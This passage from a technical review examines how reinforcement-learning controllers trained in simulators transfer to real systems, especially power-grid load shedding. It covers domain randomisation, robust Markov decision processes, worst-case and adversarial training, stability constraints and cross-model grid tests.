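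Engineers often choose the ranges for simulator parameters by judgement and sample uniformly from them. *Shaping Laser Pulses with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls this process brittle. The policy is unprepared for the real system if the ranges are too narrow and performs worse there if they are too wide.

Recorded data can replace some of the judgement. Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, analyse a method that fits the distribution to recordings before training starts. For each recorded step, it takes the probability that a simulator assigns to what actually happened next, and averages this over simulators drawn from p. It then chooses the p that maximises

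Σ log E[P_ξ(s′ | s, a)]

where s is the recorded state, a the action, s′ the next state, and the sum runs over all recorded steps. They prove that, as the data grow, the fitted distribution closes in on the true parameter values.

The proof assumes that the real system is one of the possible simulators, that only the true values reproduce its behaviour, and that every recorded step has a positive probability. These conditions are hard to meet on a grid. A noise-free simulator gives zero probability to almost any real measurement, so the fit needs a noise model. Recordings of normal operation contain no stalled motors, so they give no information about the voltage at which motors stall, and the range for that voltage has to stay wide however much data there is.

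A grid's inertia constant varies from hour to hour, so its range has to cover that variation even if the engineer can calculate each hour's value perfectly. A shrinking range is right for the case Fickinger and colleagues study, which has one fixed set of true values.

### From random textures to adaptive ranges

He and Xu (2026), in *What Transfers in Robot Learning?*, trace modern domain randomisation to a 2017 experiment by Tobin and colleagues, who trained an object detector entirely on synthetic images with random textures, lighting and camera positions. The detector located real objects to within about 1.5 cm. Peng and colleagues then applied the idea to the simulator's physics. In 2019, OpenAI trained a robot hand to handle a Rubik's Cube using automatic domain randomisation, which widens the ranges of the randomised parameters as the policy improves.

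Since about 2021, simulators that run thousands of robots in parallel on one graphics processor have made the additional episodes quick to run. One team trained a four-legged robot to walk on flat ground in under four minutes. More recently, researchers have used language models to propose the randomisation ranges, with results that matched those of human designers, though He and Xu leave open whether this is suitable for safety-critical choices. They also found that the evidence for transfer in robotics is weaker than the number of successes suggests. Of the 185 claims they graded, which covered several kinds of transfer, only 15 both isolated what had transferred and reported how much the results varied. They found no independent replications.

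Widening the ranges gradually is a form of curriculum, in which training starts with easy cases and adds harder ones. *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026) tests this on a cart that has to swing a pole upright. In one experiment, the uncertainty in three motor parameters grows from 0 to 5% over the first 100 episodes. Another experiment randomises all the model's parameters, then tests the trained policies in simulation under a severe disturbance. The pole reached the top in 88 of 100 runs with the curriculum, 83 with no randomisation, and none with full randomisation from the start. The difference between 88 and 83 could easily be chance. The failure of every run with full randomisation is more striking, but the paper also lists an average time to reach the top for those runs, so that result may contain an error.

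A curriculum can add new kinds of uncertainty as well as widen the ranges of existing ones. Yonezawa, Yonezawa and Kajiwara (2026), in *Continual Uncertainty Learning for Robust Control of Nonlinear Systems*, train a controller to suppress vibration in a simulated car powertrain. They start with the nominal model, then randomise the masses, then the damping. Next they add backlash (the play between gear teeth), which the nominal model leaves out, and finally randomise its width. A network trained in stages tends to lose what it learned earlier, so they penalise changes to the weights that mattered most in previous stages. A curriculum for grid control could start with the nominal model, vary the inertia and the delays, and then add motors that stall.

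Other methods adjust the distribution using feedback from the real system. BayRn, which He and Xu describe, searches for the training distribution that produces the policy with the highest return on the real system. Like the method of Anand and colleagues, it needs trials on that system, so it cannot be used for grid emergencies.

### Why memory helps

A policy trained on many systems would perform better if its input identified the one it was controlling. The policy can often infer this from recent observations and actions.

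Suppose a 60 Hz grid is losing frequency at 0.6 Hz per second. This could mean a loss of 0.1 per unit with H = 5 s or 0.08 per unit with H = 4 s, since only the ratio of the two affects the slope. The controller sheds 0.05 per unit of load. If H is 5 s, the fall slows to 0.3 Hz per second and the grid is still short by 0.05 per unit. If H is 4 s, the fall slows to 0.225 Hz per second and the grid is short by only 0.03 per unit. A policy that keeps a record of the earlier slope and its own action can therefore tell the two grids apart and shed the right amount next, which a policy that receives only the present frequency can't do.

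A policy can have memory in two ways. It can receive a fixed number of past measurements, like the ten snapshots that Huang and colleagues gave their load-shedding controller, or it can be a recurrent network, which carries a learned summary from step to step. With a recurrent network, the designer doesn't have to choose in advance which parameters the policy should estimate.

Peng and colleagues compared these designs on the real arm. The recurrent policy succeeded in 89% of 28 trials. A policy that received the last eight states and actions succeeded in 70% of 20 trials, and one without memory in 67% of 12. A memoryless policy trained without randomisation failed all ten trials. With so few trials, the recurrent policy's advantage could be partly due to chance, but chance is very unlikely to explain the difference between 67% and zero.

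They also trained recurrent policies, each with one quantity held fixed. Success fell to 64% without variation in the arm's masses, to 29% without variation in the time between actions, and to 25% without sensor noise. On this robot, at least, randomising only the physical parameters would have left out the two quantities that mattered most.

Adding memory to a policy without randomising the simulator can worsen transfer to the real system, because a network that can infer details of the system can also exploit the details of a single simulator. *Learning Memory-Based Control for Human-Scale Bipedal Locomotion* (2020) reports that recurrent policies for the two-legged robot Cassie transferred consistently to the real machine only when they were trained with randomised physics.

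### What the theory guarantees

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, treat the simulator as a set of M possible systems, one of which is the real one. They measure the gap differently from G above, as the trained policy's shortfall from the best possible policy for the real system. Their core argument assumes that some policy with memory falls short by at most C in each of the M systems. The policy with the best average performance then has an average shortfall of at most C, so its shortfalls add up to at most MC. Since no shortfall can be negative, the one on the real system is also at most MC.

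What remains is to find a policy with a small C. Chen and colleagues construct one that learns about the system while controlling it. For an episode of T steps, the resulting bound on the gap grows like

D √(M³ T log(MT))

where D limits the average number of steps needed to get from any state to any other. The loss per step therefore shrinks roughly as 1/√T. If every pair of systems clearly differs in at least one situation, the policy can identify the real one early, and the total loss grows only with powers of log T. Without memory, a policy can't do this, and its loss per step need not shrink at all.

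The condition on D fits grid emergencies badly because it requires that the policy can recover from any mistake, and a collapsed grid doesn't recover within the episode. Chen and colleagues prove that without this condition the gap can grow in proportion to T, which is the worst possible rate. A five-second emergency also allows only 50 actions, which leaves the policy little time to learn and then benefit from what it has learned.

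When the parameter ranges are continuous, there are infinitely many possible systems, and the main term of the bound is divided by the probability of drawing one close to the real system. If "close" means within the right tenth of each range, that probability is 1 in 1,000 for three independent parameters and 1 in 10 billion for ten. Peng and colleagues succeeded with 95 parameters, so the bound is often far too pessimistic. It still shows a drawback of adding parameters and widening ranges, which is that both make systems close to the real one less likely to be drawn.

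Sharper results exist for linear-quadratic control, the textbook problem with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. In *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025) suppose that an engineer runs N experiments on the real system and estimates its parameters by least squares. The experiments also give a confidence region that very probably contains the true values. The engineer then draws systems uniformly from this region and chooses the feedback rule with the lowest average cost across them.

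Fujinami and colleagues prove that the extra control cost of domain randomisation, compared with the ideal controller, falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the amount of data. As N grows, no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. But treating the estimate as exact achieves the same rate, so the theorem shows that randomisation loses little when data are plentiful, without showing that it has any advantage.

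Domain randomisation should help when data are scarce. In one example from Fujinami and colleagues, the system is x(t+1) = ax(t) + u(t) plus noise, with a true value of a = 1.05 and an estimate of 1.01. The example penalises control effort heavily, so the controller designed for the estimate applies only a small correction, u = −0.0424x, and the real deviation grows by about 0.8% per step. Suppose the controller is instead designed to minimise the average penalty over values of a from 0.95 to 1.07. An unstable system has an infinite penalty, so the average is finite only if the correction is stronger than −0.07x, which also stabilises the real system. In simulations with a three-variable system, randomisation found stabilising controllers with fewer experiments than designing for the estimate alone, but Fujinami and colleagues couldn't prove this advantage.

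Averaging is safe here because instability has an infinite penalty. In the load-shedding problem, the penalty for a breach is finite, so a controller can do well on average while allowing breaches in some of the systems. The theorem also assumes that the dynamics are linear, that the controller measures the whole state, and that the model has the right form.

Nguyen-Le and Matni (2026), in *On Globally Optimal Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods for Domain Randomized LQR Synthesis*, study a training loop that draws new systems for every update of a linear feedback rule. They prove that, with suitable settings, training very probably gets as close as desired to the best possible average performance. The guarantee requires a starting rule that already stabilises every system in the range. The range's width in their formula must also be at most 1/50,000, and less for systems with a high LQR cost.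 They call this condition very restrictive.

Their experiment went far beyond it, with a pole whose length varied from 0.2 to 0.8 m. Drawing eight new systems for each update produced better and more consistent controllers than reusing the same eight throughout, but took 22% more computing time. This fits the simulation optimisation bias described earlier, since a policy can exploit the peculiarities of the simulators only if they stay the same during training.

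### The price of wide ranges

Wide ranges are often criticised for making policies too cautious and training unreliable. A policy has to compromise only to the extent that it can't tell which system it is controlling. In the load-shedding problem, if H can be as low as 3 s, a timer has to act after 0.6 s to be safe in every case. This loses half the available score when H is really 6 s, whereas the frequency trigger loses none. Better measurements and memory can therefore help reduce the caution.

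Yonezawa, Yonezawa and Kajiwara (2026), in *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning*, measured the drawback of domain randomisation in simulation. They varied six powertrain parameters by up to 50% either way and trained each kind of policy five times. The table gives the average tracking error (lower is better). The conventional controller is linear and designed for the nominal model.

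| Test | Conventional controller | Randomised policy | Conventional controller plus learned correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal model | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Random parameter values | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Extreme parameter values | 1.67 | 1.48 | 1.09 |

The randomised policy beat the conventional controller only at the extremes, and elsewhere its error was about 1.5 times the controller's. Its performance also depended heavily on chance during training. In one extreme case, its error across the five training runs averaged 2.60, with a standard deviation of 1.02.

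The last column shows their remedy. The conventional controller keeps running, and the policy learns only a correction to that controller's output. In the same extreme case, the combined controller averaged 1.65 with a standard deviation of 0.18. It was still slightly worse than the conventional controller under ordinary conditions, but it avoided the conventional controller's worst failures. It later ran on a physical test bench without further training.

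The correction has a fixed maximum size, which Yonezawa and colleagues use to calculate how far the system can stray from its set-point. Their proof also assumes that the model error is bounded, which may not hold on a grid close to collapse, because the error can grow as the voltage falls. Still, the arrangement would suit a grid well, since a learned correction could adjust the decisions of existing conventional load-shedding relays within set limits.

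### Physics that no parameter contains

A more serious objection is that changing the numbers in a simulator's equations can't add a missing equation. In the previous section's stalling-motor example, the voltage is 0.94 per unit in normal operation and 0.77 after the motors stall.

Suppose the simulator represents the air conditioners as a constant admittance of 0.4, their value in normal operation, and the engineer randomises the supply reactance instead. The true reactance of 0.15 gives a voltage of 0.94 per unit both before and after the fault, and a reactance of 0.75 gives 0.77 per unit at both times. No value gives 0.94 before and 0.77 after, so even a range wide enough to include both voltages never produces that drop within an episode. A policy with memory would learn from these episodes that a healthy voltage before the fault means a healthy voltage after it.

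The theoretical results of Chen, Fickinger, Fujinami and their respective colleagues all assume that the real system is one of the simulated ones, so they do not cover cases where it is not. Fujinami and colleagues list such cases as an open problem, although they think tolerance of wrong models is a key reason for domain randomisation's success in robotics.

An experiment by Peng and colleagues provides some evidence of that tolerance. They taped a packet of crisps to the bottom of the puck, which reduced its friction and changed how it touched the table. The policy succeeded in 91% of trials, about as often as without the packet. The simulator didn't include the packet, but training had varied the puck's friction and mass widely, and much of the packet's effect probably resembled a change in those. Missing physics may therefore do little harm if its effects look like those of a parameter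 varied in training, but the stalling motors don't meet this condition.

Improving the equations first is more dependable. In a 2018 study that He and Xu cite, Tan and colleagues found that randomisation alone wasn't enough for a four-legged robot. The policy transferred only after they had built a better model of the motors and used randomisation for the remaining uncertainty. In 2019, Hwangbo and colleagues replaced the motor equations of another walking robot with a neural network trained on measurements.

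An engineer who is unsure which equation is right can also randomise the choice. Some episodes could model the load as motors that stall and others as a constant admittance, and a governor or protection relay could be present in some episodes and absent in others. The training distribution then covers structural errors, but only those involving mechanisms that someone has thought to model. Widening the parameter ranges does not add a protection function that no modeller knows about.

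## Training against the worst case

Domain randomisation maximises an average, so good results on some grids can outweigh failures on others. Worst-case training scores a policy only by its result on the grid where it does worst. The engineer chooses an uncertainty set U of possible values for the uncertain quantities ξ, and training looks for the policy π that achieves

max over π of [ min over ξ in U of J(π, ξ) ]

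The set lists what the policy has to withstand, without saying how likely any of it is.

### Load shedding with the worst inertia constant

In the load-shedding problem with H = 4, 5 or 6 s, suppose again that a breach of the frequency limit carries a 0.5-point penalty. The table gives each policy's scores and three ways of combining them.

| Policy | Scores with H = 4, 5 and 6 s | Average | Average of the two lowest | Lowest |
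|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timer at 0.8 s | 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Timer at 1.0 s | 0.50, 1.00, 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Timer at 1.2 s | 0.70, 0.70, 1.20 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Trigger at 59.4 Hz | 0.80, 1.00, 1.20 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.80 |

Among the timers, averaging again favours the one at 1.2 s, while worst-case training picks the one at 0.8 s, which never breaches the limit. The frequency trigger has the same lowest score as the 0.8 s timer, 0.80, because both act at the same moment when H = 4 s. The worst-case objective does not count the trigger's advantage on the other two grids, so training with it does not favour feedback here. Averaging the two lowest scores ranks the trigger above all the timers, and the 0.8 s timer above the other timers.

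The size of the penalty still matters. If the penalty for a breach were only 0.3 points, the timer at 1.2 s would have a lowest score of 0.90, and worst-case training would select it. Under worst-case training, a good score on one grid can't make up for a breach on another, but extra waiting time can still make up for a breach on the same grid.

Widening the set can have the same effect. Suppose H can also be 3 s, so that frequency reaches the limit after 0.6 s. A timer that is safe on all four grids now scores 0.60, and so does the trigger at its worst. The timer at 1.2 s still scores at least 0.70. With a penalty of 0.5, worst-case training would therefore choose it, even though it breaches the limit on three of the four grids. An engineer who widens the set may have to raise the penalty too.

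Worst-case training is most useful against rare failures. Suppose H is 5 s in 999 episodes out of 1,000 and 4 s in the other one. Training on the average selects a 0.8 s timer over a 1.0 s timer only if the penalty for a breach exceeds 200 points, whereas worst-case training selects it at any penalty above 0.2 points. In each of the other 999 episodes, the 0.8 s timer loses 0.2 points relative to the 1.0 s timer.

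### The robust Bellman equation

Dynamic programming usually relies on the Bellman equation, in which the value V(s) of a state is the best achievable sum of the next reward and the discounted value of the next state. The robust version uses the worst possible transition probabilities for each action:

V(s) = max over a of min over p in P(s, a) of E_p[r + γV(s′)]

P(s, a) is the set of probability distributions that the next state s′ might follow after action a in state s, and r is the reward.

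Suppose shedding load now is guaranteed to be worth 2, while waiting leads either to recovery, worth 10, or to collapse, worth −50. If the probability of collapse is 0.1, waiting has an expected value of 4 and is the better choice. If the engineer knows only that the probability is between 0.05 and 0.2, the expected value of waiting is −2 in the worst case, so the robust policy is to shed load.

Iyengar (*Robust dynamic programming*, 2002) and Nilim and El Ghaoui (*Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, 2005) developed this approach at about the same time. To solve the equation, a program starts from any guess for V and repeatedly applies the right-hand side to every state. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ, as in the ordinary case.

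The robust method requires moderately more computation. In Iyengar's tests on random problems, it needed about as many passes as the ordinary method but took about twice as long with 500 states and nearly five times as long with 2,000. In a separate set of simulated problems about when to stop a process, the robust policy's return was about 15% lower than the ordinary policy's under the estimated probabilities, but its worst-case return was more than 2.5 times as high.

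Both papers build the sets P(s, a) from recorded data, and the way they do so affects how rare events are treated. One of Iyengar's sets contains every distribution p whose relative entropy, Σ p log(p/p̂), stays below a limit, where p̂ is the distribution estimated from the recordings. If an outcome never occurs in the recordings, p̂ is zero there, so any p that allows the outcome has infinite relative entropy and is excluded at every confidence level. Nilim and El Ghaoui, in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, also describe likelihood regions, which reverse the roles of p and p̂ and can therefore include unrecorded outcomes. If 100 recorded voltage recoveries include no stalled motors, such a region at the 95% level allows a stall probability of up to about 1.9%.

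Solving the equation directly requires a table of states. Huang and colleagues' controller receives eleven measurements, and even if each had only ten possible levels, one snapshot would have 100 billion possible states. The equation is therefore more useful for understanding worst-case training than for computing a grid controller.

### What rectangularity assumes

The robust Bellman equation minimizes over transition probabilities separately for each state and action. This is valid if the worst choice for one state and action does not restrict the choice for any other, an assumption called rectangularity. In effect, an adversary picks the transition probabilities to make the controller perform as badly as possible, and rectangularity lets the adversary choose again for every state, action and moment.

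A rectangular adversary can change the inertia constant H partway through an event, but real grid parameters don't behave this way. Suppose a grid loses 0.1 per unit of generation and the controller sheds 0.2 per unit of load after 0.8 s, which leaves a surplus of 0.1 per unit. If H stays fixed, frequency takes another 0.8 s to return to normal, whatever H is, because low inertia speeds up the fall and the recovery equally. If the adversary uses H = 4 s for the fall and H = 6 s for the recovery, the recovery takes 1.2 s, so the policy trains against a response that no fixed H could produce.

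The assumption also removes the benefit of memory. In an example from *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026), a controller repeatedly chooses between two actions without knowing which leads to a good state worth one point and which leads to a bad state worth nothing.

- If the adversary can choose each action's outcome separately, it makes both actions lead to the bad state, and no policy earns anything.
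- If it has to make one action good and the other bad, but can swap them every round, a controller that tosses a coin earns half a point per round on average.
- If the good action stays the same throughout, a controller with memory tries one action, observes the result, and earns a full point in every later round.

An unknown but constant H is like the last case. Training against a rectangular adversary does not reward a policy for inferring H from the first second of a disturbance, since the adversary could change H in the next.

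Iyengar suggests that rectangularity may suit road traffic, where conditions can change before a driver returns to the same junction, but not fast data networks, where conditions change slowly by comparison. A five-second grid emergency is more like the data network. He also proves that, for policies that depend only on the current state, an adversary who can change the probabilities each time a state is visited does no more harm than one who must keep them fixed. The adversary in this proof can still choose separately for different states, so the result doesn't resolve the inertia example.

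Dropping rectangularity altogether makes the problem much harder. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) notes that even approximating a policy's worst-case score is then NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently for all large problems. Two weaker versions of the assumption offer a compromise. The first, s-rectangularity, makes the adversary choose the outcomes of all actions in a state together, as in the coin-toss case. The second, r-rectangularity, builds all transitions from a few shared factors, so a change in one factor affects many states at once. *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) proves that under r-rectangularity there is still an optimal policy that depends only on the current state.

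*Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) reformulates the problem for sets that limit the total error across all states. For one family of these sets, the worst case can be computed efficiently. *Policy Gradient for Continuous-Time Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) covers systems that evolve continuously, as a grid does. Its analysis relies on rectangularity, and it suggests that extending the analysis to other sets may require an extra term that grows with the distance from the nearest rectangular set.

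Wang and Si (2026), in *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs*, use learning to avoid the difficulty. They assume the system is fixed but unknown, and prove that a policy is worst-case optimal in the long run if its average loss per step shrinks to zero on every system in the set. Such a policy can perform very badly at first, so they construct one that starts with the best policy for the worst system and keeps testing whether the observations fit that system. If they don't, it switches to a learning algorithm for a while. The result concerns long-run averages and assumes that the best achievable average doesn't depend on the starting state, an assumption that excludes irreversible collapse, so it is better suited to routine voltage control than to emergencies.

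### Training on the worst fraction of episodes

Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016), in *EPOpt*, offer a practical compromise between the average and the worst case. Their method maximises the average return over the worst fraction ε of simulated systems, a measure called conditional value at risk. With ε = 1 it is ordinary domain randomisation, and as ε approaches zero it approaches worst-case training. The algorithm works as follows:

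1. Choose a probability distribution for the uncertain parameters, and start with an untrained policy.
2. Draw N sets of parameters, and run one episode with the current policy on each.
3. Find the return Q below which a fraction ε of the episodes fall.
4. Discard every episode with a return above Q.
5. Adjust the policy to raise its return on the remaining episodes.
6. Repeat from step 2 for a set number of rounds.

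Rajeswaran and colleagues used N = 240, so with ε = 0.1 the policy learned from about 24 episodes per round. Training was unstable when they used a small ε from the start, because the policy never saw enough good episodes. They used ε = 1 for the first 100 rounds, then the smaller value for another 100.

They tested the method on a simulated one-legged hopping robot, varying its mass, ground friction, joint damping and joint inertia. The table gives returns over a grid of parameter values.

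| Training | Average | 10th percentile | 5th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| One nominal model | 1,710 | 414 | 352 |
| All episodes (ε = 1) | 3,224 | 1,354 | 1,198 |
| Worst 10% (ε = 0.1) | 3,063 | 2,848 | 1,618 |
| Worst 5% (ε = 0.05) | 2,889 | 2,633 | 1,662 |

Varying the model at all produced most of the gain in the average. Concentrating on the worst 10% then lowered the average by 5% but more than doubled the 10th percentile. The 5th percentile improved much less, so the policy still did badly on a few systems.

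Another test kept the mass fixed during training and varied only the other parameters. The policy still coped with a wide range of masses, though a narrower one than when training also varied the mass. This is encouraging for parameter errors that an engineer overlooks. It is weaker evidence that the policy could cope with missing equations, because the simulator modelled the mass correctly and only its value was wrong.

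Simulating grid episodes that are then discarded takes a lot of computing time. The two hundred rounds used 48,000 episodes, which would take 38 days on one processor core with the 144-bus model, even with the faster solver. Training on the worst 10% also gives limited protection against very rare failures. In the example where H = 4 s occurs once in 1,000 episodes, the method selects the safe timer only if the penalty for a breach exceeds 20 points. That threshold is far below the 200 points needed with averaging, but far above the 0.2 that would be enough if only the worst case counted. About four in five batches of 240 episodes would contain no episode with H = 4 s.

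### Training an adversary

An engineer can train a second policy to find bad parameter values, rather than drawing many values and waiting for bad ones to come up. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) treats model error as an extra force on the system. Its adversary is a neural network that pushes a simulated robot at chosen points, and the adversary's reward is the negative of the controller's. The controller learns for a number of rounds against a fixed adversary, then the adversary learns against the fixed controller, and the cycle repeats. If the adversary never changed, the controller could adapt to its pattern of forces.

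An error in the inertia constant H can act like an added force. If the simulator has H = 5 s and the real grid has H = 4 s, a power loss of 0.1 per unit makes the real frequency fall as fast as a loss of 0.125 per unit would in the simulator. An adversary that removes another 0.025 per unit in the simulator reproduces the error exactly until the controller restores the balance. After that, the error in H has no effect, but the adversary can keep removing power, so a policy trained this way may shed more load than it needs to.

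An adversary can also imitate some structural errors that random parameters can't. For example, in a simulator without motors that stall, it can reproduce the voltage drop from 0.94 to 0.77 per unit that stalling causes after a fault. To do this, it must draw about 1.2 per unit of extra reactive current at the bus, three times the air conditioners' normal current. If the engineer limits the adversary to a tenth of the load, the policy never trains on anything like a stall.

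The limit on the adversary's strength thus serves as the uncertainty set. Pinto and colleagues warn that an adversary that is too strong makes learning unstable and can always prevent the controller from succeeding, while one with no strength gives ordinary training.

The experiments compared adversarial training with ordinary training on five simulated robots, with 50 policies trained per task. Even without disturbances, the best adversarially trained policies scored 7 to 8% higher on two tasks and about the same on the other three. When the mass or friction differed from training, the adversarially trained policies usually did much better. The tests only altered the parameters of simulated robots, so they do not show that the policies would work on real equipment or cope with physics missing from the simulator.

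### The link to H-infinity control

Pinto and colleagues took their approach from H-infinity control, an older method that also treats disturbances as the moves of an adversary. Engineers use it to find a controller that minimises the largest possible ratio of the system's response to the disturbance, with each measured as the square root of its sum of squares over time. For linear systems, they can calculate this ratio exactly.

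Take the earlier example with a = 1.1 and the feedback rule u = −0.6x. With a disturbance w, the deviation follows

x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + w(t)

The largest ratio of response to disturbance is 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2. The small-gain theorem therefore implies that the deviation dies out under any model error that acts like a disturbance less than half the size of x. The error can be a wrong value of a or a missing effect, such as an extra push equal to 0.4 times the deviation three steps earlier. H-infinity control can thus cover structural errors of unknown form if their size has a known bound.

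The guarantee is conservative. If the controller's actions arrive one step late, the resulting disturbance can be up to 1.2 times the size of x, so the guarantee does not apply, even though the deviation still shrinks by about 23% per step, as calculated earlier.

A trained adversary can handle nonlinear systems, for which the exact calculation is often impossible, but it lacks this guarantee. If its training got stuck, it may miss the most harmful disturbance, making the controller appear more robust than it is.

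### When data are scarce

The theoretical advantage of worst-case methods is clearest when an engineer has little data. Besides domain randomisation, Fujinami and colleagues studied two other ways of designing a controller for a linear system from N experiments. With certainty equivalence, the engineer treats the estimated parameters as exact, while with robust control, the engineer designs for the worst system in the region around the estimate.

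Their version of robust control minimises the largest gap, across systems, between a controller's cost and the cost of the best controller for that system, rather than the worst cost itself. By this measure, the trigger would be the better choice in the load-shedding problem, because it achieves the best possible score for every H, while the timer at 0.8 s loses 0.4 points when H = 6 s.

In the previous section's example, the true value of a is 1.05 and the estimate is 1.01. Robust control stabilises this system if the region includes the true value and lies between 0.3 and 1.8. A controller designed for the largest value in any such region shrinks deviations by at least 3% per step across the whole region, so the estimate can be very rough.

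Fujinami and colleagues proved that the excess cost of robust control falls in proportion to 1/N, where earlier analyses had shown only 1/√N. Their guarantee for robust control can also apply after far fewer experiments than those for the other two methods, but its leading term is larger because it allows for the most harmful direction of error. In the simulations with a three-variable system, robust control shared domain randomisation's advantage when experiments were few, but lagged behind both other methods as data accumulated.

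These results suggest that the worst-case approach suits some grid quantities better than others. Operators can estimate inertia from generation schedules every hour, so preparing for the worst case may reduce performance for little benefit. They have few recordings of stalled motors, so preparing for the worst plausible stalling voltage makes more sense. However, the computation required limits the worst-case approach. Fujinami and colleagues point out that robust control requires demanding calculations even for linear systems, while simple gradient methods work for the other two approaches.

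### Adding a stability guarantee

A policy can do well in every training episode and still be unstable in situations that training didn't cover. Stability constraints address this by restricting the policies that training can choose. The usual tool is a Lyapunov function, a measure of how far the system is from its normal state. If the function decreases at every step from every starting point, the system returns to normal. A common form is V(x) = xᵀPx, where x contains the deviations and P is a matrix that makes V positive whenever x isn't zero. The constraint is then

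V(x(t+1)) − V(x(t)) < 0 for every x(t) other than zero

Kamal, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Constrained Imitation Learning for Performance-Guaranteed Neural Feedback Frequency Control in Microgrids*, apply this to wind turbines that support the frequency of a small grid. They first calculate good control actions for many disturbances, then train a neural network to copy them rather than learn by trial and error. To make the proof possible, they replace each nonlinear unit in the network with bounds on its output. Training alternates between copying the actions more closely and finding a matrix P for which V decreases under any behaviour within those bounds.

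A simpler linear controller shows why the stability constraint matters. Trained without it, the controller kept frequency above the limit during the first dip, but the oscillations then grew. With the constraint, frequency settled. The unstable controller would still have counted as a success under a training reward that covered only the first dip.

Frequency can go outside its limits even when the system is stable. Kamal and colleagues' network let frequency fall slightly below the lower limit in some simulations of the same linear model because it didn't copy the calculated actions perfectly. They suggest setting a stricter limit in training.

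The proof also covers only a linear model with four variables and one set of parameter values, including one inertia constant, and it assumes exact, immediate measurements. Kamal and colleagues later tested the network in a detailed nonlinear simulation, where they also set small outputs to zero. The simulation can support the design, but the proof doesn't apply to the simulated system. The proof would cover a range of inertia constants only if V decreased for every value in the range, which would leave fewer policies to choose from.

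The guarantee may not hold for an error outside the range. With the rule u = −1.1x from the earlier delay example, the deviation shrinks for every a between 0.1 and 2.1, so V(x) = x² proves stability over this wide range. Yet a one-step delay made the deviation grow. The proof is correct for every system in the set, but the set doesn't include the delayed system because no value of a represents a delay.

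## Tests on simulated power networks

A cross-model test takes a policy trained on one simulator and runs it on a different one, which stands in for the real grid. The test is safe and cheap, and the engineer knows exactly how the two models differ. How informative it is depends on what the engineer changed and whether the policy's training already included that change. A conventional controller should be tested under the same conditions, because a learned policy that still works after the change may perform worse than the equipment it would replace.

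### Voltage control with wrong line impedances

*Implementing Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Grid Voltage Control in Real-World Power Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests how wrong line data affect voltage control. Five of the seven researchers worked at ISO New England, which runs the grid in six north-eastern US states. Their controller adjusts equipment such as generator voltage set-points until every bus voltage is between 0.95 and 1.05 per unit. After each adjustment, a power-flow calculation gives the new voltages. The controller receives a higher reward if it needs fewer adjustments.

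Shi and colleagues trained policies on simulations of the IEEE 14-bus system and a synthetic 200-bus system for Illinois. They used an accurate model, models with an 8% or 20% impedance error on one line, and models with random errors of up to 20% either way on every line. They then tested all the policies on the accurate model, with 10,000 episodes for training and 5,000 for testing. On the 200-bus system, the policies came close to the best possible reward whichever model they had trained on, and typically corrected the voltages in a single adjustment. When the reward also penalised power losses, model errors affected how well the policies reduced those losses, though the researchers did not consider the effect serious.

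A rough calculation shows why voltage control tolerates such errors. Reactive power flowing through a line lowers the voltage by about the line's reactance times the flow. With a reactance of 0.1 and a flow of 0.3 per unit, the drop is 0.03 per unit, and a 20% error in the reactance changes the drop by 0.006. A policy that aims for 1.00 per unit has a margin of 0.05 on either side, about eight times the change caused by the error. If a bus still falls outside the limits, the controller can try again with the new measurements.

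Small errors in losses matter more because there is no range in which all results count as equally good. Penalising losses can also push a policy towards the upper voltage limit. A load that draws constant power needs less current at a higher voltage, so raising the voltage from 1.00 to 1.05 per unit cuts line losses by about 9%. Close to the limit, a voltage error of 0.006 per unit is enough to cause a violation.

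The accurate model lay slightly outside the training conditions in the single-line cases and in the middle of the range in the random case. Shi and colleagues don't say whether they redrew the random errors during training, which would make the random case a form of domain randomisation. They also didn't compare the policies with a conventional controller, so it's unclear whether an ordinary optimiser with the same wrong impedances would have done as well.

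These results are weak evidence of how the controller would perform in an emergency, because the steady-state model has no inertia, delay or oscillation, and the controller always acts on a grid that has already settled. Errors can also rarely build up, since the policy usually needs only one step.

The same impedance error can matter much more in a dynamic model. If the reactance between two regions is 20% higher than in the simulator, a swing at 0.25 Hz slows to about 0.23 Hz. After five seconds, it lags the simulated swing by almost 40 degrees, so actions timed for the simulated swing come too early.

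Shi and colleagues tested only outages, not impedance errors, on New England's own network. They simplified a model of about 21,000 buses to about 1,200 and trained a policy on 20 outages of one or two elements. They then tested it in 5,000 scenarios covering ten new outages, and it corrected the voltages in one adjustment each time. Because the outages were new, the policy can't simply have memorised a response to each. But the test again used settled power flows, which leave out the disturbance that follows the loss of a line.

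An operator may still not want to use a policy that passes such tests. In another experiment on the 200-bus network, a policy controlled 17 transformers with adjustable taps, which wear out with use. When the reward did not account for this wear, the policy moved the taps on all 17 transformers in 2,605 of 10,000 scenarios. A reward for leaving equipment alone reduced the number of moves.

### From a single bus to a distribution network

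He, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Hierarchical Coordinated Control with Continuation-Aware Policy Learning*, tested a larger change in the model. They controlled a virtual power plant, a group of small resources that an operator runs as one plant, in this case solar panels, a battery, electric-vehicle chargers and air conditioning. They trained the policies in a simulator that connected everything to a single bus, then tested them without further training in a detailed model of a distribution network with line losses, varying voltages and network limits. Leaving these features out of the training simulator is a structural error.

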